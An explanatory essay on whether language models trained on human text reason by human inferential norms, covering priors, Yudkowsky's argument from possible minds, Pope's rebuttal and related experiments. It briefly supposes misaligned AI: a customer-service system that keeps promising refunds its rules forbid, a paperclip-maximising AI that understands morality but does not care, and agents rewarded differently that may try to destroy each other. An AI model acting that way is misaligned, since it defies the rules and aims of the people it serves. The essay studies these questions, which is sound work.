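# Whether AI trained on human data reasons by human standards, given that other kinds of mind are possible

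## What are inferential norms, and what would it mean for an AI to share them?

An inferential norm is a standard for moving from evidence or premises to a conclusion. The rules of logic are inferential norms, and so is a preference for simple explanations over complicated ones. People mostly follow such standards without noticing, and mostly assume that whoever they are arguing with follows them too. That assumption is usually safe between people but much less clearly safe with an AI, which could in principle draw conclusions by standards that no human would recognise. However, the most capable AI systems today are language models, neural networks that developers first train to predict text. People wrote most of that text, so the models may have learned human inferential norms from it.

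### Logic, priors and persuadability

Modus ponens, one of the simplest rules of logic, lets us conclude "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". For example, if the shop shuts at noon on Sundays, and today is Sunday, then the shop shuts at noon today. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of philosophical debates, uses modus ponens as its example of a rule that works the same way whatever its premises are about.

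But logic alone does not settle what to believe. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out an objection largely due to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone who believes both premises of a modus ponens, and then meets strong evidence against the conclusion, may do better to drop a premise than to accept the conclusion. If a shop's sign says it is closed at three on a Sunday afternoon but the door is standing open, it is sensible to doubt the sign. So two reasoners can agree about which arguments are valid and still believe different things, because they disagree about which belief was less certain to begin with.

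Disagreements of that sort are often disagreements in priors. A prior is how likely a reasoner thinks each possibility is before seeing the evidence. Suppose a neighbour has put her bins out on each of the last ten Tuesdays. Almost anyone would expect them out next Tuesday as well. Yet the ten observations fit equally well with the hypothesis that she uses Tuesdays for ten weeks and Thursdays after that. People favour "every Tuesday" because they thought the simpler pattern was more likely before they observed anything.

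Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) describes two reasoners who see five balls drawn from a barrel, four red and one white. Both revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and make no arithmetical mistakes, but they disagree about the chance that the next ball will be red. The first began by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely and arrives at 5/7, following Laplace's rule of succession (after *k* reds in *n* draws, the chance of another red is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)). The second arrives at 2/7. Yudkowsky does not spell out the second reasoner's prior, but one that gives this result is certainty that the barrel started with six balls of each colour and that nobody puts any back, so two red and five white remain.

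Persuadability, the loosest of the three notions, covers which messages change a reasoner's stated beliefs or actions, and by how much. When a mechanic says that the brake pads have worn thin, most drivers pay for new ones without looking at the old ones, but they would give less weight to the same remark from a passenger. They are relying on an expert's word, and communities differ over whose word deserves that weight. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use the term "epistemic norms" for what a community counts as valid argument, credible evidence and reasonable hypothesis, and they hold that these vary from culture to culture. They cite research on bow makers among the Hadza, a hunting people of Tanzania whose bows work very well. Most of the makers justified their designs by saying that this was the Hadza way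 or that the elders had taught it so, whereas an engineer would probably want a test.

Persuadability also includes susceptibility to influences that nobody would defend as a standard, such as flattery or repetition, so it is partly a fact about what works on a given reasoner. Similarly, to call an argument compelling is to say that it in fact changes what a particular reasoner believes or does, and the same argument may have no effect on another reasoner.

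### Four things that "sharing a norm" can mean

An AI might share a norm in four easily confused senses: it can state the norm, it can apply it when asked, it applies it unprompted, or it endorses it on reflection.

The gap between stating a rule and applying it is an old puzzle. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid, and also accepts that if they are true the conclusion must be true, but still declines to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds another premise to cover the refusal, the Tortoise accepts that one too, and months later they have passed a thousand steps. The Tortoise accepts the rule as a statement but does not infer the conclusion, and adding more statements cannot replace that inference.

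People tend to be better at following rules of inference than at stating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be properly sensitive to a rule of logic without having the concepts to formulate it, and plenty of people who reason well about opening hours have never heard of modus ponens. Language models learn from textbooks as well as from everything else, so for them stating a rule can be easier than following it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often misapplied the concepts they had just defined. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) gives a starker example, using problems about sellers who compete by choosing a location. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, described the right strategy in about three cases out of ten but carried it out in only one of 135. The newer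 GPT-5-mini did better. Under one test condition, it acted correctly exactly as often as it described the correct action, about a quarter of the time.

Applying a norm on request is also different from applying it when nothing in the situation calls attention to it. The clearest numbers on this come from research on a related ability, understanding other people's minds. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave short stories to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The model was right 99.4% of the time when asked directly about a character's state of mind, but only 28.9% of the time when asked what the character would do next, which requires using the same fact. Each question offered two answers, so the second score is worse than guessing. Adding a reminder of what the character believed raised it to 63.2%, so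 a good part of the failure came from not using information the model could already report. All the models in these experiments are small or a generation or more old, and their scores are no guide to what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. The results do establish that a model can have one of these abilities without another, so it is unsafe to infer one from another.

Endorsement is the hardest of the four to define. Everyone sometimes breaks the norms they endorse, so endorsing a norm can't require always following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a formulation from the philosopher William Taschek, on which acknowledging the authority of logic involves being able to recognise logical mistakes, including one's own, when one is sincere and reflective, perhaps after some prompting. This is hard to test in a language model, which may say "You're right, I made a mistake"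 only because people like to read it. A fairer test would point out a real mistake on one occasion and an invented one on another, and check whether the model retracts only when it should. Some philosophers would still want more. Millière and Buckner describe a demanding view of reasoning on which a reasoner must take its premises to justify its conclusion, and whether a language model can do this is disputed. For prediction, outward behaviour is probably what counts, meaning whether the system stands by the norm under scrutiny and keeps using it to correct itself.

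A system could have the first two abilities and lack the others. Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to answer customers. The system can write out modus ponens and gets every textbook exercise right. Its instructions include the line "if an order is more than thirty days old, it does not qualify for a refund", but when a customer writes in about an order that is forty-one days old, the system promises a refund. A supervisor then shows it the rule and the age of the order together and asks what follows. The system correctly answers that the order does not qualify. Yet it does not treat its earlier promise as a mistake, and it promises a refund to the next customer whose order is too old.

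### How developers make a language model

How an AI could acquire any of these norms depends on how people train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages, pretraining and post-training. Companies publish little about how they train their most advanced models, so what follows describes common practice, not any one company's method.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest part of training. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. The model then receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to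 make that token slightly more probable. This continues for weeks or months, often over trillions of words, according to Millière and Buckner. The result is a base model, which continues almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. The model continues learning to predict text, now on these examples, until it answers like an assistant.

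The next stage is training on human ratings, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) breaks into three steps. First, people compare alternative responses and say which they prefer. Second, a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these comparisons to predict what people will prefer. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely, while keeping the changes small enough to preserve its command of language. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.) The third step is a form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour without showing the model what to say. Raters presumably favour answers that strike them as credible and well argued, so this training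 can pass their sense of what is convincing to the model fairly directly.

Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes software, and the program compares the answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sums up the training sequence by saying that demonstrations teach form, preferences teach taste and checkable tasks teach judgment. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their skill from this kind of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training, which includes this reinforcement learning, and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models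 and more pretraining.

The stages differ in how much they depend on people. A model that picks up a norm from human text or human ratings inherits it. But when a program checks a model's sums, the result doesn't depend on whether the working looks human. If a norm spreads because it helps get sums right, a learner that had never seen a human sentence might acquire it too, which would be convergence. In practice, inheritance and convergence mix. For instance, developers now train some models partly on the output of other models, so human writing influences them indirectly.

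### Two considerations, and what hangs on them

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, human, artificial or other, including those no one will ever build. Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, however good, this space contains a mind that rejects it, because a mind is a physical system and one could always specify another system that responds differently to the same words. On this view, how convincing an argument is depends on the mind that processes it. An argument that convinces every human might therefore fail to convince an AI, and one has to know how the AI works to know how it will respond.

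The other consideration is that developers train actual AI systems on human writing and then adjust them to human ratings, rather than picking them at random from the space of possible minds. Leibo and colleagues remark that a model trained only on text from 1950 would absorb very different unspoken norms about authority and public discussion from one trained on text from 2025. They treat standards of reasoning as norms that a learner absorbs in the same way. There is also some direct evidence that these systems reason like people, including errors in logic that resemble human ones. On this view, the best first guess is that such a system will respond to an argument as a well-read person would.

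Anyone who predicts how an AI will respond to an argument makes an assumption about its inferential norms, often without saying so. Yudkowsky was arguing against the hope that nobody needs to build a certain moral principle into an AI because any AI would inevitably arrive at it. More modest plans depend on similar assumptions. A company may expect to talk a system out of a mistaken course by explaining the mistake, and a fraudster may expect the system to fall for the same things people do.

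The forecasts also require different senses of sharing. A system that marks students' proofs only needs to apply the rules of logic when asked. An agent that works alone for a day on somebody's accounts has to notice, unprompted, that two of the entries rule out a third. If a system helps to train its own successor, it may matter a great deal whether it would keep the norm if given the choice. A logic quiz is the easiest test to run, but it gives direct evidence only about marking proofs.

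## What does the argument from possible minds prove, and what does it leave open?

Yudkowsky argues that no argument persuades every possible mind. He starts from the premise that a mind is purely a physical system, so whenever it accepts a conclusion, something physical happens in a neuron, a transistor or some other part. He thinks many people half-believe that every mind contains a reasonable core, which can examine the mind's own programming and overrule the parts that make no sense. If every mind had such a core, a good enough argument might reach it in all of them. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* denies that the core exists. A programmer's code is not advice that an AI may refuse, because "the code is the AI".

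The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is a physical event inside it.
2. Given any physical system that accepts an argument, one can specify another that receives the same argument and does not accept it.
3. So for every argument there is a possible mind that does not accept it.

Yudkowsky supports the second premise with a thought experiment. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind agrees with some persuasive argument. He then imagines a nearly identical mind in which a "little gray man" climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, which signifies disagreement. The gray man is a joke, and an extra line of code would do the same thing. No law of physics rules out this second mind, so anyone who claims that the argument convinces all minds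 has to suppose that something would prevent the change in output.

A difference of one transistor may seem too small to count as disagreement. The rest of the altered mind might still accept the argument and make plans that assume its conclusion, even though the mind says no. To prevent this, an engineer would have to block every effect of the argument, which is harder, though nothing in the reasoning rules it out. A program that prints the number 3 whatever anyone types is immune to all arguments, but few people would call it a mind. The gray man is a better example because he leaves the rest of the system as it was, so if the original was a mind, it is hard to see why the altered copy is not.

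Yudkowsky also makes a quicker argument from the number of possible minds. In a companion essay on the website Read the Sequences, *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he maps mind design space as a sphere in which all of humanity is one tiny dot, and says that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion possibilities. Each one is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, or for a claim that at least one has some property to be true.

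This is a fair warning against careless talk about "all minds", but it falls short as a proof. A claim can have infinitely many chances to be false and still be true, as with the claim that no even number greater than 2 is prime. To show that "every mind accepts this argument" is false, somebody has to describe an exception, and the gray man is meant to be one.

The conclusion is about which systems an argument would persuade, not whether the argument is good. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a 2013 blog post that extends Yudkowsky's claim to logic and evidence, uses the example of young-earth creationism. Some possible mind would go on believing that the Earth is a few thousand years old whatever anyone showed it, but that is no reason to doubt that the Earth has a definite age. Yudkowsky likewise thinks that arguments can still be valid and objective, as long as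 nobody defines those terms as the power to persuade every possible mind.

### Same evidence, same rule, different answers

An unusual prior is enough to make a mind resist a sensible inference, even without a mechanism like Yudkowsky's gray man to block it. In Yudkowsky's example, two reasoners see the same four red balls and one white ball, but one puts the chance of another red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7.

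Call the reasoner who uses Laplace's rule Anna. Before she sees any balls, she treats every proportion of red, *p*, as equally likely. Afterwards she weights each proportion by how probable it made the draws she saw, which is *p*⁴(1 − *p*) for four reds and a white, and takes the average:

P(next ball is red) = ∫₀¹ *p*⁵(1 − *p*) d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ *p*⁴(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 5/7

This is the same as (4 + 1)/(5 + 2).

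Ben gets 2/7 because he is sure that the barrel started with six balls of each colour and that nobody puts any back, so each red ball drawn makes him expect fewer reds. Yudkowsky made the same contrast in an earlier post, *Inductive Bias*, with an urn of ten balls. After three reds in a row, someone who knows that the urn began with five of each colour puts the chance of another red at 2/7, while Laplace's rule gives 4/5.

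Clara also arrives at 2/7, but she uses the same ordinary rule as Anna. On an earlier day she had drawn fourteen balls from the barrel, putting each one back, and got one red and thirteen white. Before the new draws she therefore put the chance of red at 2/16, or 1/8. After them she has seen five reds in nineteen draws, and the rule gives her (5 + 1)/(19 + 2) = 6/21 = 2/7. The same five draws raised Anna's estimate from 1/2, lowered Ben's from 1/2 and raised Clara's from 1/8.

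More evidence would bring Anna's and Clara's estimates closer together. After 500 draws with replacement, 400 of them red, Anna would give the next ball a probability of about 0.80 of being red, and Clara would give it about 0.78. Ben can't reach a similar estimate as easily, because he gave a seventh red ball a probability of zero, and Bayes' theorem can't be used to update on an event that had probability zero.

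Reasoners with other priors never learn from experience, or come to expect the opposite of what they have seen. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, illustrates this with two emeralds, each of which may be green (G) or blue (B). The reasoners differ only in how they spread their belief over the four possible sequences before looking.

| What the reasoner treats as equally likely | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance that the second is green, given a green first |
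|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sequence | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Each number of green emeralds | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Each number of "grue" emeralds | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

A reasoner who treats all sequences as equally likely learns nothing, though the policy looks like the most open-minded one. After seeing 99 green emeralds out of 100, such a reasoner still gives the last one a 1/2 chance of being green. Spreading belief evenly over the possible numbers of green emeralds instead produces ordinary learning. The bottom row uses "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Neth's version, an emerald is grue if it comes first and is green, or comes later and is blue. Someone who spreads belief evenly over the possible numbers of grue emeralds takes a green emerald as a sign that the next will be blue.

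It is hard to say what is wrong with the grue reasoner. One objection is that the order in which the colours appear should make no difference to the probability. With three emeralds, the grue prior breaks this rule, because it makes blue-green-green three times as likely as green-green-blue. But a grue reasoner can insist on a matching rule about the order of grue and non-grue emeralds, which ordinary priors break. Neth thinks a better defence is that if someone picks emeralds at random, and their colours have nothing to do with when anyone looks, then a prior that ties colour to order describes the situation wrongly. That is a reason to reject the grue prior, but it rests on an assumption about the world that the grue reasoner might not share. Ignoring order can also be a mistake, since a reasoner who strictly ignored it could watch green and blue alternate a thousand times and still give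 the next emerald a probability of about 1/2 of being green.

Pointing out a bad track record need not change such a mind either. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines beings who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep using a method that has always failed, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!" and by their own standard this is a good answer.

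Two reasoners can therefore share the same logic and probability theory and still draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Some philosophers object that this makes Bayesian reasoning arbitrary, since it has to start from assumptions it cannot justify to everyone. Yudkowsky replies that they are imagining an ideal student who starts with no assumptions and accepts only what reason forces on them, but that a mind with every assumption removed would be a rock.

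### Why no list of premises is enough

Yudkowsky uses the rock again in *Created Already in Motion*, an essay that discusses Carroll's Tortoise. The Tortoise will accept any premise Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion. Near the end of Carroll's dialogue, Achilles tells the Tortoise that "Logic would force you to do it!" The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic is good enough to say is worth writing down, and has Achilles add it to the notebook as another premise, where it has no more effect than the others.

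Yudkowsky argues that the Tortoise lacks the process that carries out modus ponens, which adds "Y" to a mind's beliefs whenever "X" and "if X, then Y" are already there. He calls such a process a dynamic, meaning something that happens in the mind rather than something stored there. Writing the dynamic down only produces another stored sentence. A rock has no such dynamic, so it would conclude nothing however many premises it was given.

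Similarly, a mind can reach a conclusion without acting on it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind might believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks, and still sit there. It will move only if it has a second mechanism that passes whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the parts of it that control action. Telling it that doing fuzzle things is itself fuzzle only adds another belief. The same applies to moral argument if "fuzzle" is replaced with "right". A system could follow the reasoning perfectly and agree that an act is right, yet have nothing in it that connects rightness with action.

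So argument cannot supply a reasoner's first inferential norms. People presumably get them from evolution and upbringing, and an AI gets them from the way its developers build and train it. After that, argument can change a reasoner a good deal. Yudkowsky allows that an AI might review its own code and change it for good reasons, but only because its makers had already given it a way to review code and a standard to judge it by.

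### Does a mind have to work?

Many of the strange minds in this discussion would not last long. For example, a mind that does not want to die, and knows that a certain poison would kill it, might still conclude that it should drink the poison, and die as a result. Suppose we count only minds that can function in a moderately complicated environment, meaning that they tend to get what they want more often than if they had not wanted it. Perhaps some arguments would compel all of those minds, at least in mathematics.

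The danger is that "functioning" comes to mean "reasoning as we do". In the discussion under *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, one reader defended universally compelling arguments as those that would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Another objected that "sufficiently sane" seemed to mean that the mind uses modus ponens and expects the future to resemble the past, which would reduce the defence to the claim that minds with our norms have our norms. The reply was to define a sane mind without reference to any norm, as one with a strong enough tendency to reach true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. If such minds turn out to use modus ponens, that is a fact about what leads to truth. Defining "functioning" by whether a mind gets what it wants avoids circularity in the same way.

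This reply works for rules that a mind uses constantly. A creature that expected the opposite of whatever had happened before would step in front of cars because cars had always been dangerous so far. In a world like ours, few such creatures would survive. But the restriction does much less to show that a mind must accept any single argument. A mind whose gray man objects only to one theorem in number theory could live a long and comfortable life. The 2013 post similarly describes minds that function well in general but can't be moved on particular questions. Sometimes refusing an argument even benefits the person who refuses it, as in Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his job depends on his not understanding it.

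The more often breaking a norm leads to failure, and the worse the failure, the more likely learners are to adopt that norm. This process, called convergence, affects any learner, human or not. It gives some reason to expect that an AI working in our world will share much of our logic and our habit of learning from experience, whatever it was trained on, but much less reason to expect agreement where disagreeing has no bad consequences for the system.

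Limiting the claim to functioning minds might restore universally compelling arguments in arithmetic and still leave no moral argument that motivates every AI. A standard thought experiment imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Some readers in that discussion pointed out that such an AI could know exactly what people call moral, predict their moral judgements without error, and not care. It would still be functioning well by its own standards, so the limit would not exclude it.

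The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a more radical reason for doubting that wholly alien reasoners are possible. He argued that we can interpret a creature as having beliefs only if we find most of them true and sensibly connected by our own standards. If he is right, a creature that broke all our norms at once would not be a reasoner. His argument still allows for a mind that reasons normally apart from one odd gap. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* anticipates people who say that anything that doesn't think their way is "by definition" not a mind. Even if that were true, it would be little comfort in practice, because such a system would still move money if a bank connected it to its accounts.

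### From "such a mind exists" to "expect such a mind"

For almost any single argument, then, a mind that rejects it is possible, and often a fairly capable one. A forecast about the next AI needs something more. Let A be an argument and D a description of how developers build the system. The probability that the system accepts A is the total probability of all the minds that accept it:

P(the system accepts A | D) = Σ P(*m* | D), adding over every mind *m* that accepts A

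We can infer from the existence of a mind that rejects A that this sum leaves out at least one mind, but not how much probability it leaves out.

Suppose there are only eight possible minds, and seven of them reject argument A. Counting minds gives the next AI a 1/8 chance of accepting A, but this assumes that developers are equally likely to produce each mind. If their training method produces the eighth mind with probability 0.9, the chance of acceptance is 0.9. If it instead produces one of the other seven with probability 0.9, the chance is at most 0.1. In both cases, seven possible minds reject A, so knowing that some or even most possible minds reject it isn't enough to predict whether the next AI will.

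A head count assumes that each of the eight minds is equally likely, so it isn't a neutral starting point. One could instead group the minds by verdict, give "accepts" and "rejects" equal chances, and get 1/2. The same problem arose with the emeralds, where treating sequences as equally likely gave 1/2 and treating numbers of green emeralds as equally likely gave 2/3.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments that count possible minds to a mistake common among creationists. They calculate that the odds of a protein assembling itself by chance are something like one in 10⁷⁷ and conclude that evolution is impossible. The calculation leaves out that natural selection keeps each small success and that things that work tend to resemble each other. For example, the proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Similarly, AI developers start with working systems and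 human-made data rather than drawing minds at random. The closest thing to a random draw in current AI is a large, untrained neural network with random weights, which produces noise.

The comparison shows what is wrong with the random draw, but it does not show that a structured search would produce minds like ours. Evolution had plenty of structure, and it produced crabs as well as people. Gyges concedes that something non-human could easily differ from people as much as crabs do, and probably more.

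A forecaster who does not know what training favours can still assign probabilities. In the world of eight minds, they might think it equally likely that training gives the eighth mind a probability of 0.9 and that it gives all eight the same probability. Their forecast for the eighth mind is then ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.125, or about 0.51. Evidence about training would change this figure, but learning that mind design space is larger than anyone thought would change it only if it also changed the forecaster's beliefs about training. The number of arguments that have to succeed also matters. If a system has a 0.9 chance of accepting each of ten arguments, and the chances are independent, it will accept all ten only about 35% of the time. In practice the chances are unlikely to be independent, since the same training shapes the system's response to each argument.

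Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* argues against the idea that any AI "must inevitably" arrive at a certain morality, and against the gentler hope that an AI free of human interference would find its own way to virtue. One possible exception is enough to refute the first idea, and it would be unfair to read the essay as claiming that we should expect AI to be such an exception. The essay also warns against saying that no minds do something, so it doesn't support the view that an AI could never share our norms. Yudkowsky grants that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human, though he adds that this would not be philosophically the same as persuading every possible mind. He points out that humans share a brain design, and such common features can make an argument reliable within a group of minds.

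Yudkowsky's forecast about the systems people will actually build is a separate and much bolder claim. Gyges quotes a version in which a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. Gyges thinks the phrase makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two sets of minds, and that the whole case for inevitable disaster rests on counting minds.

The objection that nobody draws minds at random does not answer a better version of the argument, which first excludes every mind that would have done badly in training. Many very different minds may remain. They agree on everything the developers tested and disagree elsewhere, just as "bins out every Tuesday" and "Tuesdays for ten weeks, then Thursdays" give the same instructions for the first ten weeks. Gyges classes this as a counting argument too, and is right that it still has to weight the remaining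 minds by how likely training is to produce them. Those likelihoods depend partly on which patterns neural networks tend to learn when several fit the data equally well. The forecast is also about what an AI would want, and an AI could share all our standards of evidence and still want something else.

### How different can the minds people build be?

Yudkowsky later compared the space of minds to a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that the sphere is the wrong picture. Real data with many dimensions almost never fill the space available to them, but lie along thin, tangled strands with vast gaps in between. He expects the same of the powerful minds that people could build in the near future.

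Pope's first reason is that few learning methods work well. Researchers have tried many others, such as networks that edit their own weights, simulated evolution, and learning rules copied from biological neurons, with mostly disappointing results. In his view, the successful method is close to what the brain does, with a great deal of prediction directed by a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. His second reason is that data is limited, so developers who want a powerful system have to train it mainly on human text, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pope expects the data to shape a mind more than the details of the method do. If he is right, most of the probability in P(*m* | D) falls on minds that have a lot in common with ours.

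The point about data seems sound for systems that begin with pretraining, though it does not establish what a system learns from the data. The comparison with the brain is weaker now than in 2023, because developers rely far more on reinforcement learning. Pope also cites two experiments as evidence that networks with similar training differ little internally.

One of them concerns whether separately trained networks organise information alike. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and two networks usually turn the same word into quite different lists, so the later layers of one cannot use the output of the other's earlier layers. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) chose a set of reference items and described every other item by how similar the network made it to each of them. This is like locating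 a town by its distances from London, Leeds and Cardiff, which works even when two maps have different grids. With this shared description, the researchers could attach the later part of one network to the earlier part of another without further training.

Combining parts from different networks worked, but scores fell. In sorting questions by type, networks scored 88.1 out of 100 with their own parts and 75.9 with parts from a different design. In sorting encyclopedia topics, the score fell from 97.4 to 80.5, and results varied widely between runs. Without the shared description, the mixed networks scored only 21.5 and 7.0 on the two tests. Moschella and colleagues also took a classifier trained to tell positive product reviews from negative ones in English and attached it to networks for other languages. It scored 90.1 with English, 82.8 with Spanish, 78.5 with French and 65.7 with Japanese.

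So the likeness between the networks is real but far from complete. It also concerns only which items a network treats as similar, and not how it draws conclusions. Two doctors can group symptoms in the same way and disagree about which diagnosis the symptoms support. The networks in these experiments are also small by current standards and did nothing resembling argument.

The other experiment Pope cites is weaker evidence. He reports that researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, in a network with nearly 30 million, and infers that training leads to a region with very few dimensions. In the 2021 version of the paper, *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues), the figure of 40 is for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. ImageNet, the larger and harder collection that Pope mentions, needed 120. That is still a tiny number, so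 the discrepancy matters less than where the 40 came from.

Li and colleagues first trained each network normally, saving its weights after every pass through the pictures, and found the 40 directions in which the weights had moved most. They then reset the network to the same starting point and trained it again, letting the weights move only in those directions. The accuracy was about as good as before, at 70.2% against 68.9% for the largest network, which has 28.5 million weights. This shows that a network can be trained well using only a few directions, but each network's directions came from its own earlier run, so the result doesn't show that different networks move in the same directions.

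Another comparison in the same paper shows how much the first run contributed. On a small network with 78,330 weights, earlier researchers needed 7,982 random directions to reach accuracies of 58% and 70%. Li and colleagues reached 85% with 15 directions taken from a previous training run. The few dimensions are easy to find only for someone who already knows the path training took. A few dimensions could still allow many minds, since 40 dimensions with ten settings each give 10⁴⁰ combinations.

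Some people who share Pope's outlook argue more generally that brains and language models must end up with similar models of the world, because both learn by trying to predict much the same data, using methods that approximate Bayesian reasoning. The standard counterexample is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. It would need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it.

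AIXI could have the same data as a person and the same aim of predicting it, and it would do the Bayesian reasoning perfectly. If the general argument were sound, AIXI would therefore think much as people do. Yet it might predict what a neighbour will do by simulating the neighbour's whole universe in full detail, which no human does. Defenders of the general argument have answered that AIXI's simulations would contain human minds and their thoughts. But a system can contain an accurate model of a fanatic's reasoning and use it only to predict the fanatic, without reasoning that way itself.

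They can give a better answer, which is that AIXI cannot be built. Real networks have limited size and time, as brains do, and shortcuts that suit one may suit the other. This is plausible. AIXI is still a counterexample to the claim that similar data and similar objectives guarantee similar minds. But like the gray man, it is only one more possible mind, and it does not change how probable the buildable ones are. Estimating those probabilities requires examining real networks, including their internals and their responses to arguments.

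Agents that agree perfectly about the world can still disagree about what to do. Two AIXI agents with the same starting assumptions and observations would make identical predictions. If their designers reward them for different things, they will still act differently, and may try to destroy each other. An argument that a bridge will collapse on Friday would convince both agents or neither. If the argument went on to conclude that they should close the bridge, perhaps only one would do so.

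## Does learning to predict human writing make a system reason like a human?

Pope's argument that human data confines AI to a small region of mind design space depends on what a system learns from that data. To predict human writing well, a language model must be able to produce the conclusions people draw. But it might reach them by a different method, or produce them only when predicting what someone else would write.

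### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), adding over all *N* tokens

For example, take a text that continues with two particular tokens, and use natural logarithms:

- Model A gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, so its loss is (0.69 + 0.22) ÷ 2 = 0.46.
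- Model B gave them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8, so its loss is (2.30 + 0.22) ÷ 2 = 1.26.

The loss formula has no term for truth. Suppose 80% of the people who post answers to a puzzle online give the same wrong answer, and the rest give the right one. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50 on the answer token. A model that gives the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 has an average loss of 1.86, even though it is much better at the puzzle. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation in that context.

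If the puzzle appears in a mathematics textbook, the right answer is far more likely to follow, and a good predictor will adjust its probabilities accordingly. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for following many different standards of reasoning and identifying which one a particular writer uses, without singling out one as the model's own.

The training loss depends only on the probabilities a model assigns, not on how it computes them. If two networks give the same probabilities, they have the same loss, even if one works through a puzzle as a person would and the other uses a method no person has thought of. A 2023 blog post, *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, compares this to a person working out what a computer program will print. The computer translates the program into machine instructions and carries them out one by one, but a person can predict the output without doing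 this in their head.

The example is good, but it also supports the other side. A person predicting what a computer will print for "3 + 5" doesn't trace the machine instructions but still adds 3 and 5. Whether a predictor does the same thing as the process it predicts depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. Two systems that draw the same conclusions from the same premises can share a norm of reasoning even if their neurons or circuits have little in common.

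### Three routes to a shared norm

A language model can inherit a human norm of reasoning in two ways. It can copy the norm from text, for instance because thousands of writers infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P". Human raters can also select for the norm by preferring responses that meet their own standards of argument. The only other route is convergence, in which a system arrives at the same norm without needing human data.

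When people and a model make the same correct inference, any of these routes could explain it. Shared errors are more informative. The same odd mistake on two exam papers suggests that one student copied from the other, while the same right answer does not. Likewise, if a model makes a characteristic human error, such as judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, this suggests that it inherited the error from people, because the error does not help anyone get correct answers.

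The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the error would have been without human data. Suppose a certain error would occur with probability 0.6 under inheritance and 0.1 under convergence. Observing the error then multiplies the odds in favour of inheritance by six. A correct inference might have a probability of 0.95 under both, so observing it would leave the odds unchanged.

The weak point is the 0.1. People and neural networks both need shortcuts, and a shortcut that works on most problems may fail on the same unusual ones whoever uses it. For example, people who add column by column often get a single digit wrong, and so do language models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes work by Levy and Geva, who found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place and used them to explain these mistakes. Any system that handles numbers digit by digit would be prone to such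 errors, even if it had never seen a person make one, although the decimal notation itself was chosen by people.

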